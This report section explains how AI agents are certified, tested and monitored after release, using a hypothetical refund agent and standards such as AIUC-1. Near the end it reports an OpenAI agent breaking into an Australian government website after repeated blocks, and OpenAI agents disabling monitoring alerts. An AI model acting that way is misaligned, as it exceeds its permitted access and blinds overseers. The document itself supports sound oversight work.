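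The table compares five assessments. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up that wrote AIUC-1, a standard for agents. BSI is the British Standards Institution. NCC Group is a security firm that assessed gateway software made by the British company FIOR. The gateway checks what agents try to do and blocks actions they have no permission for.

| Subject | Who tests | What they examine | How often | What the company receives |
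|---|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management (ISO/IEC 42001) | An accredited certification body | Policies, responsibilities and risk reviews for AI | Yearly, with a full renewal every third year | A certificate for its management system |
| An agent and its controls (AIUC-1) | An auditor for the controls, AIUC for the agent's behaviour | 51 requirements and thousands of staged attacks and mishaps | Controls yearly, behaviour quarterly | A certificate for the agent, valid for 12 months |
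| A finished application's performance (BSI) | BSI | The quality of the application's answers | No interval announced | An evaluation of its strengths and weaknesses |
| One protective component (FIOR's gateway) | NCC Group | 72 claims about the product's own security | Again for each new version | A report and a label, but no certificate |
| Compliance with the EU's AI Act | Usually the provider itself | Documents, risk management and test results | Before release and after a substantial change | Usually the provider's own declaration |

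ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI, not how any agent behaves. An auditor might ask the builder who approves a new model and look at records of past approvals. A builder that had a sensible procedure but skipped it when the model changed would probably keep its certificate until at least the next audit. The standard's strength is that national accreditation bodies inspect the certifiers, and a companion standard sets requirements for the certifiers' competence and impartiality, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

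BSI's October 2026 scheme for language models comes closer to what customers see because it tests the finished application, including the company's own data, instructions and safeguards. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists measures such as correct answers, consistency with the facts, relevance and offensive language. These are all measures of text, so they suit a chatbot better than an agent that pays refunds. BSI launched two other schemes at the same time. One assesses how a company manages the risks of a single AI product and ends in a certificate. The other prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the AI Act.

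The FIOR assessment shows how narrow a good result can be. NCC Group reviewed evidence that FIOR supplied, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It found no unmet claims, and its only doubt was whether people with disabilities could install and use the product securely. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* explains that the method tests whether a product can protect itself, not whether it stops every harmful thing an agent might do. A shop whose builder uses the gateway would therefore learn little from the result about how its agent handles refunds. The full report might be more useful to the shop, because NCC Group documented outgoing connections to a service that FIOR hosts, although FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's systems.

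The AI Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for the shop's refund agent, because paying refunds isn't a high-risk use. If the agent also decided who could pay in instalments, its provider would have to assess it, but wouldn't need an outside assessor. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products under EU law. BSI is still working toward that status, so its biometric service can't yet issue the formal certificate. Biometric Update warns that a voluntary certificate can't replace an assessment the law requires.

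### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is the assessment in the table that most directly examines what an agent does. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to offer standards, audits and insurance together (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The July 2026 release of the standard has six domains. Its text appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

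| Domain | Requirements | Of which outside tests | What it could cover at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Keeping one customer's order away from another |
| Security | 10 | 1 | Resisting a complaint that contains a fake manager's approval |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Avoiding dangerous advice about a faulty kettle |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Not inventing a refund policy or misusing the refund tool |
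| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Logging refunds and naming who approves a new model |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Preventing use of the agent for cyber-attacks or weapons |

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the controls each year. The first was Schellman (2026), a US audit firm, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the same service. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor must review the agent's live code, settings and logs. AIUC tests the agent's behaviour every quarter, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

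The quarterly tests use thousands of scenarios modelled on real incidents, from prompt injection to made-up answers. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI runs and analyses the tests, and people make the final check.

AIUC's submission uses a hypothetical refund agent to show how the two kinds of evidence fit together. The risk is that the agent pays an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The auditor looks for a list of permitted tools, limits on transactions and a record of every tool call. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. A report records what they found, what the company fixed and what risk remains, which gives a shop far better evidence than a policy document.

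However, an agent can earn the certificate without flagging risky outputs for human review or letting users pause or redirect it, because both are optional. The four requirements in the reliability domain cover only invented answers and unsafe tool calls. None of the certificate's 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so an agent that miscalculates one refund in 20 might still pass.

The number of tests can also mislead. If an agent passed 5,000 scenarios without a failure, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.06%, but only if the scenarios were independent draws from the situations it will face. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that the figure of 5,000 includes many versions of the same attack, and that what matters is whether the scenarios fit the agent's tools and permissions. Mindgard sells such testing, but its point is sound. A library of attacks would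 probably miss the misread date, because a customer asking about a toaster that arrived 102 days ago isn't an attack.

The time between tests leaves another gap. Suppose AIUC had tested the agent in mid-November, just before the model changed. The next test would come in mid-February, and by then about 1,500 customers could have missed out on refunds they were owed if nobody noticed. The standard requires a company to list the changes that need formal review and to test them itself before release, but that would help only if the list included new model versions.

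In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Zeltser is a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates. The shop should also ask whether the testers used its own set-up, because AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured and controlled the agent properly.

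### Who checks the certifier?

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC also partly judges work that it helped to produce. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, describes a four-to-eight-week preparation process in which AIUC's staff look for gaps in the applicant's controls and then help to close them.

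Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Zeltser also sees familiar weaknesses in letting the applicant choose its own auditor and decide what counts as the agent, a term AIUC-1 doesn't define. Auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. Clients also choose and pay their auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, which creates the same problem, but the body that wrote that standard doesn't audit, certify or insure anyone.

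AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. Rajiv Dattani, one of the founders, argues in *Underwriting Superintelligence* that nobody will buy the insurance if a standard is too strict, and that insurers will pay for the accidents if it is too lax. He was speaking on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC. The founders cite as precedents Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, which set rules for buildings and inspected houses, and Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical goods.

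The argument works well for whoever pays the claims, but that doesn't seem to be AIUC. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC designs and prices the policies while a licensed insurer issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how low the claims are. Suppose a builder pays a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC keeps $15,000, plus another $5,000 if claims stay low. If the agent causes a $1 million loss, the insurer pays $1 million and AIUC loses the extra $5,000. AIUC may also lose the insurer's business, which is probably the stronger incentive, but that would happen only after the losses appeared.

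The reply also doesn't cover agents whose owners buy the certificate without the insurance, since no insurer behind AIUC loses money if one of them fails. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* addresses a similar problem among the companies that make the most advanced AI, and proposes requiring liability insurance so that insurers have their own capital at stake in the risk assessment. The founders' argument would be much stronger if AIUC required insurance with every certificate and covered part of each loss itself.

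AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". In October 2026 it announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established report on a company's general security controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA's independence rules for its members may make the audit of controls more rigorous, but AIUC would still benefit when more companies adopt the standard it wrote.

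There is plenty of evidence of demand for certification. KPMG, the accounting firm, has had one of its agents certified and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among others with certificates. Evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses is much harder to find. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, took out the first insurance policy tied to AIUC-1 in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) claims that more than 5,000 simulations "proved the robustness" of the product, but gives no failure rate. The policy is less than a year old, so insurers can't have much of a claims record yet.

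A buyer would learn more from the share of applicants that failed at first, the results of quarterly retests, and a comparison of claims on certified and uncertified agents. Even that comparison would need careful interpretation, because companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful than others. Mindgard adds that AIUC publishes no procedure for what happens when a certified agent fails a retest.

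### The reliability case

A reliability case is a written argument that links a claim to its conditions and evidence, and lists what would void it. It resembles the safety case, which has been used for decades at British nuclear sites and in other dangerous industries. Readers of a reliability case can look for weak steps themselves instead of having to trust a certifier's judgement, as they would with a certificate.

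Pan and colleagues fill one in for the California self-driving tests. They state what the cars are for, where and when the evidence applies, what counts as a failure (a car leaving autonomous mode, which isn't the same as a crash), how they measure it, and what the data leave out. These details affect what they can conclude. Failures per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but it varied so much from month to month that the fall could be due to chance. They conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring and not report progress.

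A case for the shop's agent might look like this.

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Job | Answer questions about orders, pay refunds up to $200 and pass everything else to staff |
| Claim | At most 1 request in 100 ends in a wrong payment, a wrong statement or unauthorised access to data |
| Operating conditions | Customers who write in English about orders from the past 90 days, with named versions of the model, instructions and tools |
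| Evidence on ordinary requests | 3,000 different past requests, checked by staff, with no more than 20 failures |
| Evidence on leaked addresses | The order system never sends addresses to the model, software fills in the recipient of each email, and testers failed to get round either control |
| Monitoring | Staff check a random sample of live requests each week |
| Known limits | Customers may type addresses into their messages, and the agent may miss a vague report of an electric shock |
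| What voids the case | A new model, instruction, tool or data format, a new language or country, a higher refund limit, or a live failure rate above 1% |

The limit is 20 failures because an agent that failed exactly 1 request in 100 would fail about 30 of the 3,000, and would fail 20 or fewer less than 5% of the time. Passing is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. The test isn't too harsh on a decent agent, since one that fails 1 request in 200 would pass about 92% of the time. At $1.50 per check, the test would cost the shop $4,500.

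The shop can't confirm its target for leaked addresses by testing, so that part of the case relies on design, since the agent can't leak an address it never receives. That argument is strong as long as the order system works as described, which an engineer can check in an afternoon. It doesn't cover an address that a customer types into a complaint, so the table lists this as a known limit.

Whether a model's written reasoning should count as evidence is an open question. Pan and colleagues would fail a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning, since the same reasoning could go wrong next time. AIUC objects that the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its answer, and Pan and colleagues accept that a fluent explanation can be made up afterwards. AIUC prefers records of what the agent read, which tools it called and what happened next. For a refund desk, AIUC's approach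 is safer. Staff can confirm that the agent opened the right order and paid the right amount, and they can still read its reasoning for clues when something goes wrong.

A reliability case has its own conflict of interest, because the company that wants to use or sell the agent usually writes the case. An independent reviewer can reduce the problem by choosing the test requests and trying to break the argument. In a proposal to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggested a similar approach for banks' riskier uses of AI. AIUC's version records which system the reviewers assessed, what they found, which risks remain, who decided to go ahead and which changes require another review.

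### Why aircraft software is easier to certify

Aviation regulators approve flight software before anyone depends on it, using a method that relies on properties AI models lack. Under the industry's main standard, DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code and to a test. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised every condition behind every decision in the code. Engineers can't do this for a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can point to the ones that handle delivery dates. So most of the evidence about an agent has to come from running it and watching what it does.

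An assessor learns less from running an agent than from running flight software, because an agent's results vary between runs, so testing each scenario only once can miss a dangerous failure. Pan and colleagues add that results also change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and who judges the answers. A certified failure rate should therefore come with the exact version of the test that produced it.

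The worst failures come from conditions that ordinary testing rarely reaches. AIUC's attack scenarios find some of these failures quickly, but the share of scenarios an agent fails doesn't measure how often it fails with customers.

Evidence about agents also goes out of date faster. An aircraft maker controls its flight software and has to justify changes to the regulator, whereas most agent builders rent a model that another company can replace. FIOR's founder said its assessment took less than six months, which is quick for a security review. The result applies only to version 26.2 of the gateway, and each later release needs reassessment. If an agent gets a new model every few months, the version under review could be replaced before a review of that length was finished. Besides a new model, AIUC lists new instructions, data sources, permissions, suppliers, types of customer and kinds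 of attack as changes that should prompt a fresh look.

Aviation certification has conflicts of interest too. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But the regulator had the power to ground the whole fleet, and eventually did. A voluntary certifier that finds a dangerous agent can only withdraw the certificate.

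Some parts of an agent are much more like flight software than the model is. The program that enforces the shop's $200 limit is short and always gives the same output for the same input, so an assessor could examine nearly everything it does. It is therefore easier to certify that the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day without approval than to certify that it pays the right customers. If the shop can afford only one outside assessment, it would probably benefit more from a review of its limits than from a general test of the model.

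### Standards that are still being written

Formal standards bodies have so far produced more guidance than tests that an agent can pass. In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the initiative encourages industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely with other systems and one another. Identity and permissions were an early focus, and the ten tenets for agent identity that NIST published in October are part of the same line of work.

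Neither the tenets nor NIST's general framework for managing AI risk comes with a certificate, though private companies can build certification schemes on them, as BSI has. NIST is also drafting a method for evaluating AI systems. Pan and colleagues describe its four stages: setting objectives, designing tests for the particular setting, taking measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. The method would help people write a reliability case, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

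The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group on trust and identity for people and agents in July 2026, backed by 54 governments and 48 companies. Biometric Update reports that the group is working on how to prove that a person or business has legally authorised an agent to act for them. Neither FIOR's identity checks nor a certificate for the agent's behaviour would prove that authorisation on its own.

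Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if its provider has followed the matching harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has formally recognised. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but the work ran late. The delay was one of the main reasons the Commission gave for proposing to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025.

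These standards matter most to builders of agents that sort job applications or assess credit. The builder of the kettle shop's refund agent doesn't have to follow them, so if the shop wants outside evidence, it has to ask for it in the contract.

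## How is an agent kept reliable after release?

The shop's agent passed its test on 3,000 past requests, but that result is valid only until the agent or its surroundings change, and the shop may never hear about the change.

### Why an unchanged agent gets worse

Drift is engineers' term for a shift in performance over time. It can happen even if the shop never changes the agent, because other companies control most of what the agent depends on. The misread delivery dates and the payment service's switch to cents are examples. A slowdown in the courier's tracking system could also cause drift if look-ups timed out and the agent started deciding claims without the delivery record.

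An agent's error rate can also rise because customers start asking for different things. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of ordinary refunds wrong, but 10% of refunds on gifts, because the person complaining is not the person who paid. In October, gifts make up 2% of refunds, and the overall error rate is about 0.7%. In January, they make up 20%, and the rate rises to 2.4%, even though the agent handles each kind of refund as well as before.

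The right answer to the same request can change over time. If the manufacturer recalls a kettle, for example, a customer who reports a cracked one now needs a safety warning as well as a refund, so a reply that offers only the refund is no longer correct.

Pan and colleagues list errors on sentinel cases among the signs of drift. A sentinel case is a request with a known right answer that the shop reruns on a schedule. The shop could replay 40 of them every night in a copy of its systems and have a program check the answers. Since the requests never change, a new wrong answer points to a change in the model, a tool or a data format. Several answers would have become wrong on the first night after the model began to misread dates. Sentinel cases can't reveal a change in the customers, so the shop also has to check live requests.

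### Trying a new version on a few customers

When the builder knows about a change in advance, it can release the new version gradually. At first the new version runs in the background on copies of live requests, and the scaffold records its tool calls without carrying them out. Then it handles a random 5% of real requests, about 17 a day, while the old version handles the rest.

In two weeks the new version would receive about 230 requests and normally propose to refuse about 5 of them. If it misread dates, it would propose to refuse about 17. The old version's refusals wouldn't rise in the same two weeks, so the season couldn't explain the difference. Staff would have about 12 wrong refusals to correct, compared with about 240 if every customer had moved to the new version at once.

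A small trial can miss rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 230 requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%. The trial also requires both versions to be available, which the shop can't arrange if its supplier replaces the model without notice.

### An alarm for wrong refunds

After the full release, staff keep checking a random sample of refunds. Suppose they check 100 of the roughly 460 refunds each week against the order record and the complaint, which costs $150. The agent normally gets 1% of refunds wrong. The shop wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 5%, which would mean 100 wrong refunds a month instead of 20.

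In a normal week the sample contains one wrong refund on average, but sometimes two or three by chance. The shop has to choose how many should trigger an alarm.

| Wrong refunds that trigger the alarm | False alarms at the normal 1% rate | Chance of an alarm each week at a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | About 4 a year | 88% |
| 4 or more | About 1 a year | 74% |
| 5 or more | About 1 every 5 or 6 years | 56% |

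An alarm threshold of four is a reasonable choice. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the alarm would go off within two weeks 93% of the time. With three, staff would investigate a false alarm every few months and might start to ignore the alarms.

This alarm would have been slow to catch the misread dates, which only doubled the rate of wrong refunds to about 2%. At that rate it has a 14% chance of going off each week, so it would have taken about seven weeks on average. Counting refusals works much better. The agent normally proposes about 7 refusals a day, and the misread dates would have raised that to about 23. An alarm set at 15 refusals a day would give a false alarm about once in ten months and would almost certainly have gone off on the first full day.

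Refusals are also easy to count, because the scaffold already records them. Other useful counts are hand-overs to staff, tool errors, steps per request and calls that the fixed rules rejected. A rejected $64 refund on a $48 kettle costs the shop nothing, but a sudden rise in such rejections is an early sign of trouble.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures tend to cluster. In the Californian self-driving records, Pan and colleagues found that the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce, and Pony AI's was three times. The shop should therefore try its thresholds on several months of past records before relying on the table.

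Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, from extra logging to isolating the system. After four wrong refunds in a week, the shop might require staff to approve every refund until someone finds the cause. A leaked address would justify stopping the agent at once.

### Retesting, and going back

Some changes should prompt a retest even if no alarm has gone off. The shop can list these changes in advance and ask its suppliers to report the changes they make.

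| Change | Who usually makes it | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model provider or builder | Everything, including the prompt injection and privacy tests |
| Instructions or refund policy | Shop or builder | Requests that the change affects, and a sample of the rest |
| Tool or data format | Order-system supplier or payment service | Every kind of request that uses the tool, including lost confirmations |
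| New products, languages or types of customer | Nobody in particular | A fresh sample of real requests |

If a new version does badly, returning to the previous one is usually the quickest fix. The builder should store each model version together with its instructions and tool descriptions, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions.

Going back to an earlier version of the agent doesn't recover refunds already paid or remove notes from the agent's memory. If the faulty version wrote "kettle too old for a refund", the restored version would read the note and might refuse the customer again. Marking each note with the version that wrote it lets the shop find and delete the bad ones. If the model provider has withdrawn the old model, the only fallback is for staff to handle the refunds themselves, which would take about 100 hours a month for 2,000 refunds at three minutes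 each.

### Learning from each failure

Engineers in other industries use a loop called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Pan and colleagues apply it to AI by treating a new model, a changed policy or a tighter limit as a repair, then checking whether it worked.

For the misread dates, the loop would start when a staff member sees the agent refuse a refund on an order that arrived 46 days ago. She reports the request number, the versions of the model and instructions, the order system's output and what the customer lost. Whoever analyses the reports notices that all the affected orders arrived in the first eight days of a month, and traces the cause to the date format. The builder fixes it by having software calculate each order's age, and adds the failed requests to the test set so that the tests catch the fault if it returns.

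The last step is to compare failure rates before and after the repair, which requires counting tasks as well as failures. Suppose staff find 30 wrong refunds in 2,000 checks before a repair and 36 in 4,000 checks after it. The failure rate has fallen from 1.5% to 0.9%, even though the count has risen. If the repair had done nothing, a gap that large would still appear about 4% of the time, or about 14% if the failures clustered as much as Waymo's. The shop should probably keep checking for another month or two before it calls the repair a success.

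Public lists of AI incidents also rarely record how many tasks the agents performed. Pan and colleagues consider such a list useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates. They add that no public record of agent failures in real use yet includes the number of tasks, the software versions and the settings.

### Ten practices for agent incidents

Some failures are too serious to wait for a weekly sample. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The table is based on their document and a National Law Review summary, and includes a possible version of the practices for the refund desk.

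| Practice | What the agencies recommend | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Narrow access, a short list of permitted network connections and a fast way to stop the agent | The refund limits and stop switches |
| 2. Staff readiness | Severity scores, drills and a channel for reports from outsiders | A drill in which staff take over refunds for an hour |
| 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, scaffold, computers and network, with decoys to catch a straying agent | A fake order that no real request needs |
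| 4. Secure monitors | Attacking one's own monitors to find their weaknesses | Testing whether a customer's note can fool the model that reads the logs |
| 5. Evidence | Tamper-resistant logs that include blocked actions, with people confirming key facts | Keeping the refund calls that the rules rejected |
| 6. Shutdown | Stopping the agent, pausing similar ones and cancelling any credentials it reached | Pausing every copy of the agent |
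| 7. Recovery | Replaying the incident to check that the new controls would catch it | Replaying the misread dates before refunds resume |
| 8. Affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and sharing timelines | Writing to customers who wrongly lost refunds |
| 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then volunteering information about incidents and near misses | Reporting a leaked address to the data protection regulator |
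| 10. The public | Publishing information when and where rules require it | A notice on the shop's website |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices may also apply to deployers. Some of the advice, such as preserving the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), doesn't help a shop that rents its model. However, the agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses and wrong settings frequently, and this assumption behind the controls is relevant to everyone.

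Unauthorised financial transactions can count as control incidents, but not when prompt injection is the main cause. A $200 refund might therefore count if the agent paid it because it misunderstood its job, but wouldn't if the cause was a fraudster's note, even though the shop would lose the same amount. The shop should record both kinds of refund in its own loop, since the same refund rules limit both.

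National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company was reasonably careful. It also notes that preserving so much evidence can conflict with privacy limits on logs, a conflict companies should resolve before an incident.

### Eighty-four days without notice

A case from Australia shows why the agencies recommend telling affected parties. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). After repeated blocks on a public Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

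The agent read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the website |
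| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency reports it to the national cyber security centre |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident |

The June, 10 September, 15 September and announcement dates come from the official transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the emails and texts released in parliament that give the August date and the details of the agency's response.

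OpenAI sent its email after 84 days, 55 before its records show the break-in and 29 after. It attributed the 29-day gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company can send a short warning while it checks the facts and correct it later. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

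Services Australia didn't know about the flaw for those 12 weeks, so it couldn't fix it or investigate while the evidence was fresh, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. The first email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that they were accessed, but OpenAI's later statement listed them among the things the model accessed, according to A News. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

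Australia's government was partly responsible for the delay. Its systems didn't detect the break-in, and the inquiry will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the mailbox was for tip-offs about security flaws and that staff checked it only once a day. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

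The case is weak evidence about how often a refund agent might break into something, because the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and the review that found the break-in covered billions of runs. Late notice from a supplier is a more realistic danger for the shop. If the builder found the misread dates but waited 29 days to tell the shop, nearly 500 customers could wrongly lose refunds unless staff caught the mistakes. After 84 days, the shop would already have deleted most of the conversations under its 30-day rule. The shop's contract should require a first warning to a named person within a day or so, even if the facts are incomplete.

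### Logs the agent can't change

Alarms, repairs and investigations depend on accurate records. According to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during coding tasks. Companies should therefore keep logs and alarm settings where their agents can't alter them.

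The shop's refund agent can't edit files, so it poses little danger to the log. A coding agent that maintains the shop's software could pose much more danger, because the alarm is part of that software. The log should be kept in a separate system and written through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The scaffold and the order system should write the entries, since a model that writes its own record can leave things out.

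The logging software can make later changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody changes an old refund from $200 to $20, the fingerprints for that entry and every later one no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the shop should send the latest fingerprint to another company every day.

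Each night, the shop can compare its log with the payment service's list of refunds to find any that were never logged, since fingerprints don't reveal these. If a refund appears only on the payment service's list, the shop's log is incomplete, and staff should find out why before the agent pays any more refunds.
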